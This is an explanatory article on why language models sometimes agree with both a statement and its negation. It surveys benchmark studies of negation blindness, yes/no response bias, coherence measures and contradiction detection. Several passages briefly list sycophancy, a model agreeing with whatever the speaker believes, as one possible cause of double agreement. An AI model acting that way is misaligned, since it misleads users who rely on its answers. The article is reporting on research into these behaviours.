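# Why language models can agree with both a statement and its negation

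## What it means to agree with a statement and its negation

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes agree with both a statement and its negation. Suppose someone tells a model that Savir must be at the party, and asks whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. In a separate conversation, they give the same premise and ask whether it is false that Savir will probably be there. The right answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, put 14,320 similar questions to 29 models. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered "yes" to 99.7% of the affirmative questions for which "yes" was right, and to 84% of the negated versions of those questions.

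The two questions about Savir form a negation pair. They differ only in polarity (whether a sentence affirms something or denies it), so the right answer to one determines the right answer to the other. Accepting both members of a pair is double agreement. Models also make the opposite mistake, double rejection. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, answered "yes" to only 45% of the same affirmative questions and correctly answered "no" to 80% of the negated ones, so it must have rejected both members of at least about a third of the pairs.

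A model's "yes" carries no information if the model would also have said "yes" to the opposite question, even though people usually treat it as informative. What this failure reveals about the model depends on its cause. The model may have processed the sentence as if "not" were absent, may favour one answer whatever the question, or may agree with whatever the person asking seems to believe.

### How a model arrives at "yes"

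A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes the probabilities separately for each prompt, so it can give "yes" a probability of 0.9 both after a question and after its negation.

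The model computes the scores from the text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list from it. These lists are the model's activations. Each layer has many attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a "not" can change what the model computes at the words that follow.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people or other models rate highly. Many recent models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Hasan and colleagues switched that off wherever a model allowed it and read only the first token of the answer, so their results are for quick replies. The same models might do better if they reasoned before answering.

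Experimenters can read a model's answer from the text it writes or from the scores it assigns to possible next tokens. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), for example, compares the logits of candidate answer tokens. The two methods can give different results. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that the likeliest first token may not match the answer the model would go on to write, and that the probability of one answer is split among its different wordings.

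### Contradictories, contraries and the scope of "not"

A pair of sentences only tests a model if one must be true and the other false. Philosophers call such sentences contradictories, and "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" are an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) explains that the law of non-contradiction rules out both being true, and the law of excluded middle rules out both being false. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false, as they would be if Socrates had middling judgement.

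With contraries, then, double agreement is always an error and double rejection may be perfectly sensible. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, ran into this when they asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals of the form "They should" and "They should not" do something. Someone who considers an act permissible but optional can reject both. The four small models in the study agreed with the "should" version 24% of the time and disagreed with the "should not" version 77% of the time, so they mostly rejected both. Elkins and Chun doubt that the models were being subtle: human coders found an explicit judgement of permissibility in only 1 of 198 responses. (A model that has to choose between "agree" and "disagree" has little occasion to say "optional", so this doesn't quite settle it.)

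"Not" also has a scope, the part of the sentence it negates. "You cannot go" refuses permission, while "you can *not go*" gives permission to stay away. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that some people stayed, which contradicts "everybody left", or that nobody left, which is only its contrary. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) builds its pairs by inserting a negation into an existing question and uses an automatic grammar check to confirm that the negation falls on the intended predicate. It also validates the questions separately, because a correct insertion can still produce a question with the wrong meaning. Vague words cause a different problem, since speakers are sometimes willing to call a borderline case both tall and not tall, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015).

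"Yes" is ambiguous after a negative question. An English speaker who does not agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing, and a Japanese "yes" to a neutral negative question confirms the negative. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) measured how much this matters for models. They asked eight models in six languages about short moral stories, and in one condition required a sentence that opened with "yes" or "no". They classified each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening word and once by having another model judge the whole sentence. On average, the two classifications disagreed on 3.3% of replies to plain questions ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and 31.3% of replies to negative ones ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?").

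A scorer who reads only the first word of each answer will thus record some double agreements that the rest of the sentence contradicts. Hasan and colleagues found a related effect. Their models answered 52% of questions correctly when the negation was part of the adjective ("Is it incorrect that...?") and 34% when it was a separate word ("Is it not correct that...?"). In ordinary conversation, the second form often invites a "yes".

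### Coherence as a sum

When a model gives probabilities, the requirement on contradictories becomes an equation:

p(A) + p(not A) = 1

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses forecasts about the US Senate as an example. The probability that women will hold over half the seats in 2035 and the probability that they will hold half or fewer must sum to one. A forecaster whose probabilities don't sum to one can be made to lose money whatever happens. Someone who puts both A and not A at 0.7 should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is true, and 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is false. The two tickets cost $1.40 and together pay exactly one dollar, so the forecaster loses 40 cents. If the probabilities sum to less than one, the forecaster loses money by selling the tickets instead.

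A gap of a given size is worse for confident forecasts than for hesitant ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) allows for this by dividing the gap, |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|, by

√( p(A)(1 − p(A)) + p(not A)(1 − p(not A)) + β )

where β is a constant that keeps the divisor above zero. Leaving β aside, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.14. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.11 also sum to 1.1, but they score about 0.30.

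*Beyond Calibration* cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, satisfied the condition almost perfectly. Hasan and colleagues point out that the experiment asked for numerical ratings in one fixed wording, so it does not show how plain yes-or-no answers change when the wording does. Coherence is also a weak requirement, because a model can meet it by answering 0.5 to everything or by being consistently wrong.

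Huang and colleagues use similar arithmetic to separate a model's judgement from its answering habits. For a negation pair, the judgement would be the average of p(A) and 1 − p(not A), and the habit would be half the amount by which p(A) + p(not A) exceeds one. A model that gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation would have a judgement of 0.7 and a lean of 0.2 towards "yes". But calling that lean a habit assumes that the model processed the "not", and we can't tell that from a single pair.

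### Four cells and several causes

To find out, an experimenter needs a true statement, a false statement, and the negation of each. The table shows how different kinds of answerer would respond if asked whether each sentence is true.

| Answerer | True, affirmed: "Paris is the capital of France" | True, negated: "Paris is not the capital of France" | False, affirmed: "Paris is the capital of Spain" | False, negated: "Paris is not the capital of Spain" |
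|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent and informed | yes | no | no | yes |
| Coherent but mistaken | no | yes | yes | no |
| Negation-blind | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Yes" bias | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "No" bias | no | no | no | no |
| Sycophantic | as the speaker believes | as the speaker believes | as the speaker believes | as the speaker believes |

A negation-blind model answers as if "not" were absent, so its answer depends only on the rest of the sentence. A model with a response bias prefers one answer regardless of the sentence's content. A sycophantic model agrees with the user.

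Suppose an experimenter asks only about France and gets "yes" twice. Negation blindness and a "yes" bias both predict this result, as does sycophancy if the person asking sounds convinced both times. Testing more true statements won't help, because the same explanations would predict "yes" twice for each pair. Adding the Spanish pair distinguishes negation blindness from a "yes" bias, because a negation-blind model now says "no" twice while a model with a "yes" bias still says "yes". Asking only about Spain would be no better than asking only about France, because two "no" answers fit both negation blindness and a "no" bias. To detect sycophancy, the experimenter has to keep the sentence the same and change what the speaker claims to believe.

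The same reasoning works with probabilities. A negation-blind model might give 0.9 to both sentences about France and 0.1 to both about Spain. Its sums are then 1.8 and 0.2, when each should be 1. These errors cancel, so a researcher who averaged the signed gaps over a balanced set of statements would find no incoherence. With a response bias, the sums err in the same direction for true and false statements.

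Hasan and colleagues reduce a grid of this shape to two numbers. Bias is accuracy on questions where "yes" is right minus accuracy on questions where "no" is right. Polarity sensitivity is accuracy on affirmative questions minus accuracy on negated ones. A model that always says "yes" scores 1 on bias and 0 on polarity sensitivity, and a perfectly negation-blind model scores 0 and 1. Real models seldom match one row of the table. Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.84 and −0.01, which is close to pure yes-saying. Gemma 4 E2B scored −0.66 and 0.32, which combines a strong lean towards "no" with lower accuracy on negated questions.

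The "false" half of Hasan and colleagues' grid consists of conclusions that do not follow from the premise, such as that Savir will probably come because he might come. They count "yes" as the right answer when they ask whether such a conclusion is false, but "he might come" leaves the matter open, and a careful reader could decline to call the conclusion either true or false. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model in the study, got only 37% of the negated questions in this half right. Yet it scored 100%, after rounding, when asked whether drawing the conclusion was valid or invalid, where the right answer is clear. Its low score on the negated questions therefore looks more like the result of careful reading than of negation blindness.

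People don't agree on which moral and political opinions are true. An experimenter can still check whether a model's answers to a statement and its negation are consistent, but has less evidence to explain any inconsistency.

### Double agreement in people

Survey researchers studied acquiescence, the tendency to agree with an assertion regardless of its content, long before language models existed. Krosnick's review, *Survey Research* (1999), found that an average of 22% of people across seven studies agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Across ten studies, 52% agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Krosnick put the average effect at about 10%. People told to guess which answer an experimenter has in mind, without hearing any question, also guess "agree" much more often than "disagree".

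*Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports a well-known example from the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. One statement was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime in the United States, and the other was the reverse. Of the respondents, 59.6% agreed with the first statement, but only 43.2% disagreed with the second. This means that about 57% agreed with the second, leaving out people who gave no opinion, so a majority endorsed each statement. The statements are contraries, since both would be false if individuals and conditions were equally to blame. That makes the result more striking, because anyone who held this balanced view should have disagreed with both, pushing disagreement with the second statement above 59.6%.

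Psychologists have explained acquiescence by an agreeable personality, and sociologists by deference to interviewers of higher status. Krosnick finds more support for an account based on effort. People tend to look first for reasons to agree, and some stop before considering reasons to disagree. As this account predicts, acquiescence is more common when questions are hard, when respondents are tired, and among people with more limited cognitive skills.

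Several recent measurements suggest that language models lean towards "no", even though they learned from the writing of people, who tend to lean towards "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models answering in English leaned towards "no" even where "no" expressed agreement. Huang and colleagues found the same lean on plain questions in all 48 of their combinations of model and language.

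## Tests of whether models understand a negated sentence

The simplest explanation for double agreement is that the model ignored the word "not". Researchers have tested this since 2019, usually by giving a model the same sentence with and without a negation and checking whether its answer changes. In some tests, the model completes the sentence. In others, it judges whether the sentence is true, answers a question or picks out the correct negation. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, so each result has to be read with its task in mind.

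### Completing "birds cannot"

BERT, a Google model from 2018, predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) took fill-in-the-blank sentences that other researchers had used to test the factual knowledge of such models and added negations by hand, producing 42,867 negated sentences. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. It also completed both "Platonism is named after ___" and "Platonism is not named after ___" with "Plato".

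How often BERT made the same first choice for both versions of a sentence depended on the kind of fact. It did so for 54% of the sentences in one group of facts from Wikidata, 31% of common-sense statements and almost none of the sentences about birth dates, where its guesses were often nonsensical. One version of ELMo, an older model, did so for 89% of the sentences in another Wikidata group. For most kinds of fact, BERT's ranking of candidate words changed less when the researchers added "not" than when they replaced the subject, for example Einstein with Newton.

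Still, "not" sometimes had a sensible effect. BERT completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by ___" with "Ferrari". After "The capital of X is not", the most likely words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which follow that phrase in writing more often than the name of a city that isn't the capital.

A fill-in-the-blank test forces a model to give an answer, and BERT had not been trained to judge whether sentences were true. Kassner and Schütze therefore trained a new BERT on artificial sentences, half of them negative. It handled unseen sentences badly when trained only to predict hidden words, but after further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every unseen test sentence correctly. So this kind of network could learn the effect of "not", at least in a tiny artificial language, but did not learn it from predicting words alone.

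Chatbots soon did better on simple cases, but they still made mistakes. In 2023, Kassner told ChatGPT that Alice was not born in Germany and asked whether Alice was born in Hamburg, which is in Germany. ChatGPT replied that it didn't know, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t*.

### Judging 381,300 sentences

García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, asked models directly whether sentences were true or false. They generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, and replaced some words at random to produce false statements. The result is a very large version of the four-way grid that distinguishes negation blindness from response bias. The table gives accuracy for all sentences of each kind, with one example. (About 5% of the sentences concern antonyms, for which the right answers follow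 a different pattern.)

| Example | Right answer | LLaMA 65B | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bills are commonly part of birds" | true | 96.3% | 86.1% |
| "Bills are never part of birds" | false | 3.1% | 96.1% |
| "Bills are commonly part of human bodies" | false | 1.3% | 94.6% |
| "Bills are never part of human bodies" | true | 99.3% | 6.2% |

LLaMA 65B, a Meta model without post-training, answered "true" to almost every sentence, including plainly false ones without a negation. It therefore agreed with both statements and their negations, but this is little evidence of whether it understood negation.

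Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, judged affirmative sentences well but labeled nearly all negated ones false. It therefore rejected both the claim that bills are part of human bodies and its denial. A model that ignored negation would have accepted both sentences about birds. Flan-T5 evidently detected the negative word but treated it as a sign that the sentence was false. Vicuna 13B, a chat assistant based on LLaMA, behaved similarly. Tests using only true facts, such as the one about birds, would have made both models appear to understand negation.

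The antonym sentences support this reading. Flan-T5 got only 22% right of the negated sentences that are true, such as "Expenditure and income are the same thing in no context". It got 98% right when the sentence denied that two synonyms mean the same thing, where the right answer is "false".

García-Ferrero and colleagues also produced almost pure negation blindness by training Vicuna on only the affirmative sentences. The model then judged 96% of new affirmative sentences correctly, but only about 6% of negated ones. It had learned the facts but almost always gave the same answer whether or not the sentence denied them.

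The benchmark's weakness is its unnatural English. Two native speakers rated a sample of 220 sentences, and their true-or-false answers matched the intended ones about 90% of the time. But one thought only 20% of the sentences were things a person might say, and the other thought 46% were. A typical example is "Bricks are made of clay in no context". The models could have failed partly because people rarely talk like this.

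### Separating ignorance from a mishandled "not"

A model may get a negated question wrong because it doesn't know the underlying fact. To rule this out, Kim, Koo and Lim gave models a passage containing the answer and scored each question together with its negation (*Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, 2025). One passage describes Jimi Hendrix setting his guitar on fire at the 1967 Monterey Pop Festival. Mistral 7B, a small model, answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who set fire to his guitar there and when asked who did not.

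Kim and colleagues count a pair of questions as a failure if the model answers the affirmative question correctly and then repeats that answer to the negated one. They call this negation blindness, although a repeated answer doesn't show by itself that the model ignored "not". Their score is the number of such pairs divided by the number of all questions. They used four question formats: yes or no, multiple choice with four options, fill in the blank, and free answer. With free answers, the scores ran from 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to 43% for GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. With multiple choice, they ran from 34% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 68% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model.

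Dividing the number of failures by all questions favours models that get many affirmative questions wrong, because those pairs can never count as failures. In the yes-or-no format, GPT-3.5 failed on 30.9% of all questions and Mistral on 31.7%, and Kim and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 was more coherent despite its lower accuracy. But GPT-3.5 answered only 75.8% of the affirmative questions correctly, against 91.0% for Mistral. As a share of the affirmative questions each model got right, failures were 41% for GPT-3.5 and 35% for Mistral, which reverses the order.

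The yes-or-no questions also have a wording problem. Because "yes" is an ambiguous answer to a question beginning with "Isn't", Kim and colleagues wrote "Is {not Beijing} the capital of China?", where the braces mean anything other than Beijing. This works for capitals because China has only one. But "Did {not Jimi Hendrix} set fire to his guitar?" means "Did someone other than Hendrix set fire to his guitar?", and more than one guitarist could have done so. A model that answered "yes" to both this question and the version without "not" would be wrong about the passage, but it would not be contradicting itself.

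Models repeated an answer more often when it was famous, as measured by Wikipedia page visits. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score differed by 31 percentage points between the least and most popular quarters of answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong association with a well-known name overrides the negation.

### Finding what "not" applies to

A model can detect a negation and still be wrong about which part of the sentence it affects. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) tests this with long sentences from English Wikipedia. For each of 1,261 sentences, the model has to pick the true negation from four options. The other three are a paraphrase, a contradiction that uses no negative word, and a local negation, which negates only part of the sentence.

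The true negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting. "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" is a local negation. It conflicts with the original, but both are false if he never submitted the report, so the two are contraries. Other local negations don't conflict with the original. "The man who owns the car is my neighbor" and "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor" can both be true of different men.

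Llama 3.1 8B chose a wrong option for 46% to 54% of the sentences, depending on the instructions and the answer format. Random guessing would have been wrong for 75%. Between 71% and 74% of the model's errors were local negations, and it rarely chose the paraphrase. It did worst on sentences that join two clauses with a word like "and". The model seems to have chosen options that contained a negative word, regardless of what the word negated. When So and colleagues asked language models to write true negations for the benchmark, the models often wrote local ones, so the team wrote the negations by hand.

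People did well on average, though some found the task hard. The task depends on the logical rule that denying "A and B" means asserting "not A or not B", which everyday speech often ignores. A low score could therefore reflect loose everyday use of "and" as well as a failure to process "not".

### Repeating the answer in 2026

Researchers at Seoul National University tested two recent commercial models and six open ones for *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026). They took questions from six benchmarks, two on facts, two on reasoning and two on images, and negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then checked the negated questions and rejected 17% of them, mostly because "never" adds a reference to time. That left 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions, and the researchers used about half of them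 in the final test.

They scored each pair in up to three steps:

1. They checked the answer to the original question and dropped the pair if it was wrong.
2. They checked whether the answer to the negated question meant the same as the original answer.
3. If it did not, they checked whether it was at least the right kind of thing, such as a city for a question about capitals.

GPT-5.6 Luna also made these judgements, even though it was one of the models under test. On a sample that three of the researchers also scored, it agreed with their majority on 98% of the decisions about repetition.

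The paper reports how often each model changed a correct answer. Subtracting those figures from 100 gives the share of correct answers that the model repeated:

| Benchmark | Negated question | Original answer | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | "What is not the capital of India?" | New Delhi | 44.7% | 33.7% |
| RippleEdits (facts) | "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___" | association football player | 56.4% | 49.0% |
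| PhantomWiki (reasoning) | "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" | Stewart Herrera | 60.9% | 33.0% |
| SynthWorlds (reasoning) | "Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne?" | Thalric Kytarathian Stormrider | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| GQA (images) | "What is not the color of the clean shirt?" | blue | 38.6% | 26.3% |
| PTR (images) | "what is not the color of the sleep area of the bed?" | blue | 42.9% | 31.4% |
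| Average | | | 52.0% | 39.7% |

The eight models' averages ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. These averages weight every benchmark equally, although SynthWorlds supplied only 840 of the 105,048 pairs. Without SynthWorlds, the averages fall to about 49% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model.

The models responded to negation some of the time, changing between 29% and 63% of their correct answers. The new answer was of the right kind in 87% to 98% of those cases.

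The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, as measured by the probability of its tokens, though the strength of this effect varied by model. One might have expected the opposite, because someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain has the most reason to leave it out. The result fits Kim and colleagues' finding about famous answers. Analysis of the models' internals suggests that "not" makes a model suppress its original answer, but sometimes too weakly.

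Models also tended to give one answer more often than any other to negated questions of a given type. If that answer is "Paris", it is correct when the question is what is not the capital of Spain, but wrong when the question is what is not the capital of France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models repeated the original answer more often when it was also their most common answer to the negated questions. This may be partly circular, since a model that keeps repeating "blue" makes "blue" its most common answer.

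### Is the question too odd?

Hardly anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", because almost any city would be a correct answer. A reader might reasonably take "not" for a mistake and reply "Madrid". The checks on the benchmark did not guard against this, because GPT-5.6 Luna was told to judge grammaticality, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility".

Some of the results fit this objection. The better a reader knows the capital of Spain, the more easily they can guess which question the writer probably meant to ask, so repetition should rise with confidence. Kim and colleagues' four-option format may also make the negation look like a mistake, because people taking a test expect one correct option. In "Who did not set fire to his guitar?", three of the options are correct and only Hendrix is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B repeated the original answer in 68% of the four-option questions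 and 34% of the free-response ones. GPT-3.5 showed no such effect, repeating it in 36% of the four-option questions and 43% of the free-response ones.

If a model repeats its answer because it takes the negation for a typing mistake, it should do so less often with "by no means" than with "not", since people are unlikely to type "by no means" by accident. The averages combine all four expressions, so they can't show whether this happens. Telling the model that the negation is intentional would also test this explanation.

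Tests with more natural material show that models have difficulty with negation even when the questions aren't odd. *Thunder-NUBench* uses encyclopedia sentences, and its instructions explicitly ask for a negation, so there is no reason for a model to treat the negation as a mistake. Jung, So and colleagues, in *Thunder-KoNUBench*, built a Korean test in which each kind of negation is about as common as in real Korean text. They tested 47 models and found that performance fell under negation. Seo, Moon and Lim, in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, added negations to the statements in existing tests for detecting made-up statements, and models struggled with the new versions. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, from May 2026, most models were almost perfect on affirmative prompts, but every model did significantly worse on negated ones.

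The odd wording probably caused some of the repetition in the October 2026 results, but it is unclear how much. The figures of 52% and 40% are therefore poor estimates of how often GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 misread an ordinary negated sentence. *Thunder-NUBench* doesn't give a better estimate for these models, because its detailed error figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, which is much older and smaller.

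### Letting the model reason first

A model that writes out its reasoning can first state that Hendrix set fire to his guitar and then look for somebody else. Kim and colleagues tried this in two ways, one of which was to ask ordinary models to think step by step. Averaged over the four formats, the failure score fell from 41% to 29% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 40% to 35% for GPT-3.5. But on yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5's score worsened from 31% to 35%. Kim and colleagues attribute such cases to early reasoning errors that carry through to the answer.

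Training a model to reason had a larger effect. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model, on 1,000 examples of worked reasoning and tested it with free answers:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on affirmative questions | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Correct on negated questions | 49.7% | 80.6% |
| Failure score | 46.9% | 17.4% |

The model's failures, as a share of the affirmative questions it got right, fell from 53% to 20%. The training examples were general reasoning problems, so the improvement probably came from longer reasoning rather than practice with negated questions.

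*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* does not state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before they answered. If they did not, their repetition rates may overstate how often they would fail when allowed to reason first.

### From a repeated answer to a contradiction

Suppose a model answers "Madrid" both when asked which city is the capital of Spain and when asked which city is not the capital of Spain. Read literally, the second answer means that Madrid is not the capital, which contradicts the first. But if the model treated "not" as a mistake in the question, both answers mean that Madrid is the capital, so they don't contradict each other.

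Even a model that takes the negated question literally has to reject Madrid and settle on another city, and it can do the first but fail at the second. For example, if "not" lowers the probability of "Madrid" from 0.9 to 0.2 and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over forty cities, each of those cities gets 0.02. A program that always picks the likeliest answer will still print "Madrid", although the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the answer being some other city. The researchers in Seoul ran their open models this way, taking the likeliest token at every step. If the same model had to say whether Madrid is a correct answer to the negated question, and its probabilities carried over, "no" would win by 0.8 to 0.2.

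*How Language Models Process Negation* reports something similar in real models. Adding "not" changed the scores of the candidate answers even when the models answered wrongly.

Results also differ between formats for the same model and the same passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku said "yes" to both versions of 50% of Kim and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, but repeated its answer to only 26% of the open-ended questions. GPT-3.5 said "yes" to both versions of 31% of the yes-or-no questions and repeated its answer to 43% of the open-ended ones. A model's repetition rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it would agree with both a statement and its negation. To learn whether a model would accept that Madrid is not the capital of Spain, an experimenter has to ask it about that sentence.

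## Contradictions placed within one text

A model asked only about the sentence "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" has to rely on what it learned in training. If the prompt also contains the opposite sentence, the model can compare the two and notice the contradiction without knowing which is true. Recent models judge contradictions in short texts much as people do, but they often miss them in longer texts, especially if nobody has told them to look.

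### "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"

Unlike the contradiction "It is raining, but it isn't," the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. Yet nobody could sensibly say it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed this puzzle, now known as Moore's paradox, in 1942. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence denies the belief that the first half conveyed.

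Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences. They took 200 simple propositions and turned each into three sentences:

- a coherent one ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay")
- one of Moore's kind ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that")
- a flat contradiction ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't")

Each model was told that someone called Robin had said the sentence and was asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and contradictions least often. People give the same ranking. The only exception was Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, when it reasoned before answering, probably because it then rejected nearly all of Moore's sentences as well.

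A bias towards "yes" can't explain this ranking, because it would raise acceptance of all three kinds equally. Negation blindness is harder to rule out, because without its "not" the contradiction becomes "The side gate is closed, but it is", which doesn't make sense either.

Because the models could also have memorised that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are odd, Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half or put other material between the halves. On average, no family of models accepted the new versions more often than the originals. They also kept the sentence but changed the situation. A teacher asks each student to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because Robin is merely reading the first half aloud. The table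 shows how much acceptance rose, in percentage points, compared with a version in which Robin simply makes a comment.

| What Robin says | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with the first half on the worksheet | +40 | +53 |
| The coherent sentence | +15 | +6 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet | +10 | −4 |

So the models did take account of whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it, but they don't seem to have done so by thinking about Robin. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked each model how likely Robin was to say Moore's sentence in each. Separately, they told the model that she had said it and asked how likely each situation was. In one situation, Robin has seen that the gate is closed but still feels that it is open, and believes the feeling. Most of the models judged that she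 would not say Moore's sentence in this situation, but when told that she had said it, they treated the situation as one she might be in. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned before answering.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they applied a general rule instead of reasoning from Robin's situation. When the prompt gave no context, 70% of the reasoning texts stated a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and then answered "no". The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of theirs. None of the texts derived what Robin could properly assert from her evidence and beliefs. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so this is only supporting evidence. If this interpretation is right, a model can classify a kind of sentence as defective without applying the same standard to its own statements.

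### Finding a contradiction in a long document

Researchers have tested models on longer contradictory texts since at least 2023, when Li, Raheja and Kumar published ContraDoc, a collection of documents that contradict themselves. This matters in practice because many chatbots answer from documents retrieved by a search system, and those documents can disagree. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested whether models could check such documents for conflicts. The models were best at finding contradictions between two documents. When a single document contradicted itself, accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 45.6%, depending on the model and the prompt. Distance doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty, since most models did as well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart.

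Distracting material may matter more than length. Tests of long inputs often hide the relevant sentences in unrelated text, which a model can easily ignore. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2025) instead used generated texts in simplified English, in which the irrelevant sentences look just like the relevant ones. The models had to find the sentences that produced a contradiction. Performance was already breaking down at 128 clauses, which would be about 1,600 tokens, while the longest texts had 2,048 clauses, or about 25,000 tokens.

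In both of these tests, the model had to find contradictions. People more often ask an ordinary question and expect the model to mention any conflict it comes across. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this with collections of news articles. They inserted sentences giving different names for the same person into two articles in different languages. For example, one article called John Delcroft the original lead vocalist of a made-up band, and the other said it was John Ashwren. They then asked the model who the vocalist was.

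They put 2,400 such questions to each of 12 models. When the articles totaled about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, never gave both names. When they totaled 25,000 words, it gave both 13 times. No model gave both names in more than 1% of its answers at either length. The models usually gave one name and did not mention the other.

The prompt encouraged this by ending with "Answer with only the full name." Östling and Kurfalı repeated some of the tests without that instruction, and the models reported more of the conflicts but still missed a large majority. They also ran the reasoning models at the lowest reasoning setting. They cite a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the best models found about 60% of inserted contradictions when they were told to look for them and reasoned at length. So whether a model reports a conflict depends heavily on the task.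 Negation blindness can't explain the failures with the two vocalists, because neither sentence contains a negation.

A model may also detect a conflict without reporting it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 examples of conflicting information within a prompt. The models often failed to resolve the conflicts, but their internal activations suggested that they had detected them.

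### Eating an apple "again"

Experimenters can also test for this kind of detection without asking the model a question. They check whether it gives a lower probability to a next word that doesn't fit the story than to one that does. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models, using short Dutch stories from experiments on human readers. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" doesn't fit, because the story never said that she had eaten an apple before.

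The models gave "apple" a lower probability in this story than in one where Megan had eaten an apple the day before, but a higher probability than in a story that mentioned only pears. Mentioning the apple that Megan did not eat therefore made the mistake more probable. Human readers also find the mistake more acceptable when the story mentions that apple.

The same pattern appeared in stories without negation, in which a different person ate the apple. Mentioning an apple at all may be enough to make the word more likely later, so partial blindness to the negation in Megan's story may not be the cause, although the pattern resembles it.

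### Problems with contradictory premises

A mathematics problem can also contradict itself. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gives the example of Jonathan, who is building a play set five times larger than James's set of 80 toys. The problem states both that he needs 2 more toys than he has and that he needs 10 more, and it asks how many he has. If the new set takes 400 toys, the first statement gives 398 and the second gives 390. A good reply would point out the conflict, but a model can easily pick one of the numbers and produce a calculation that looks correct.

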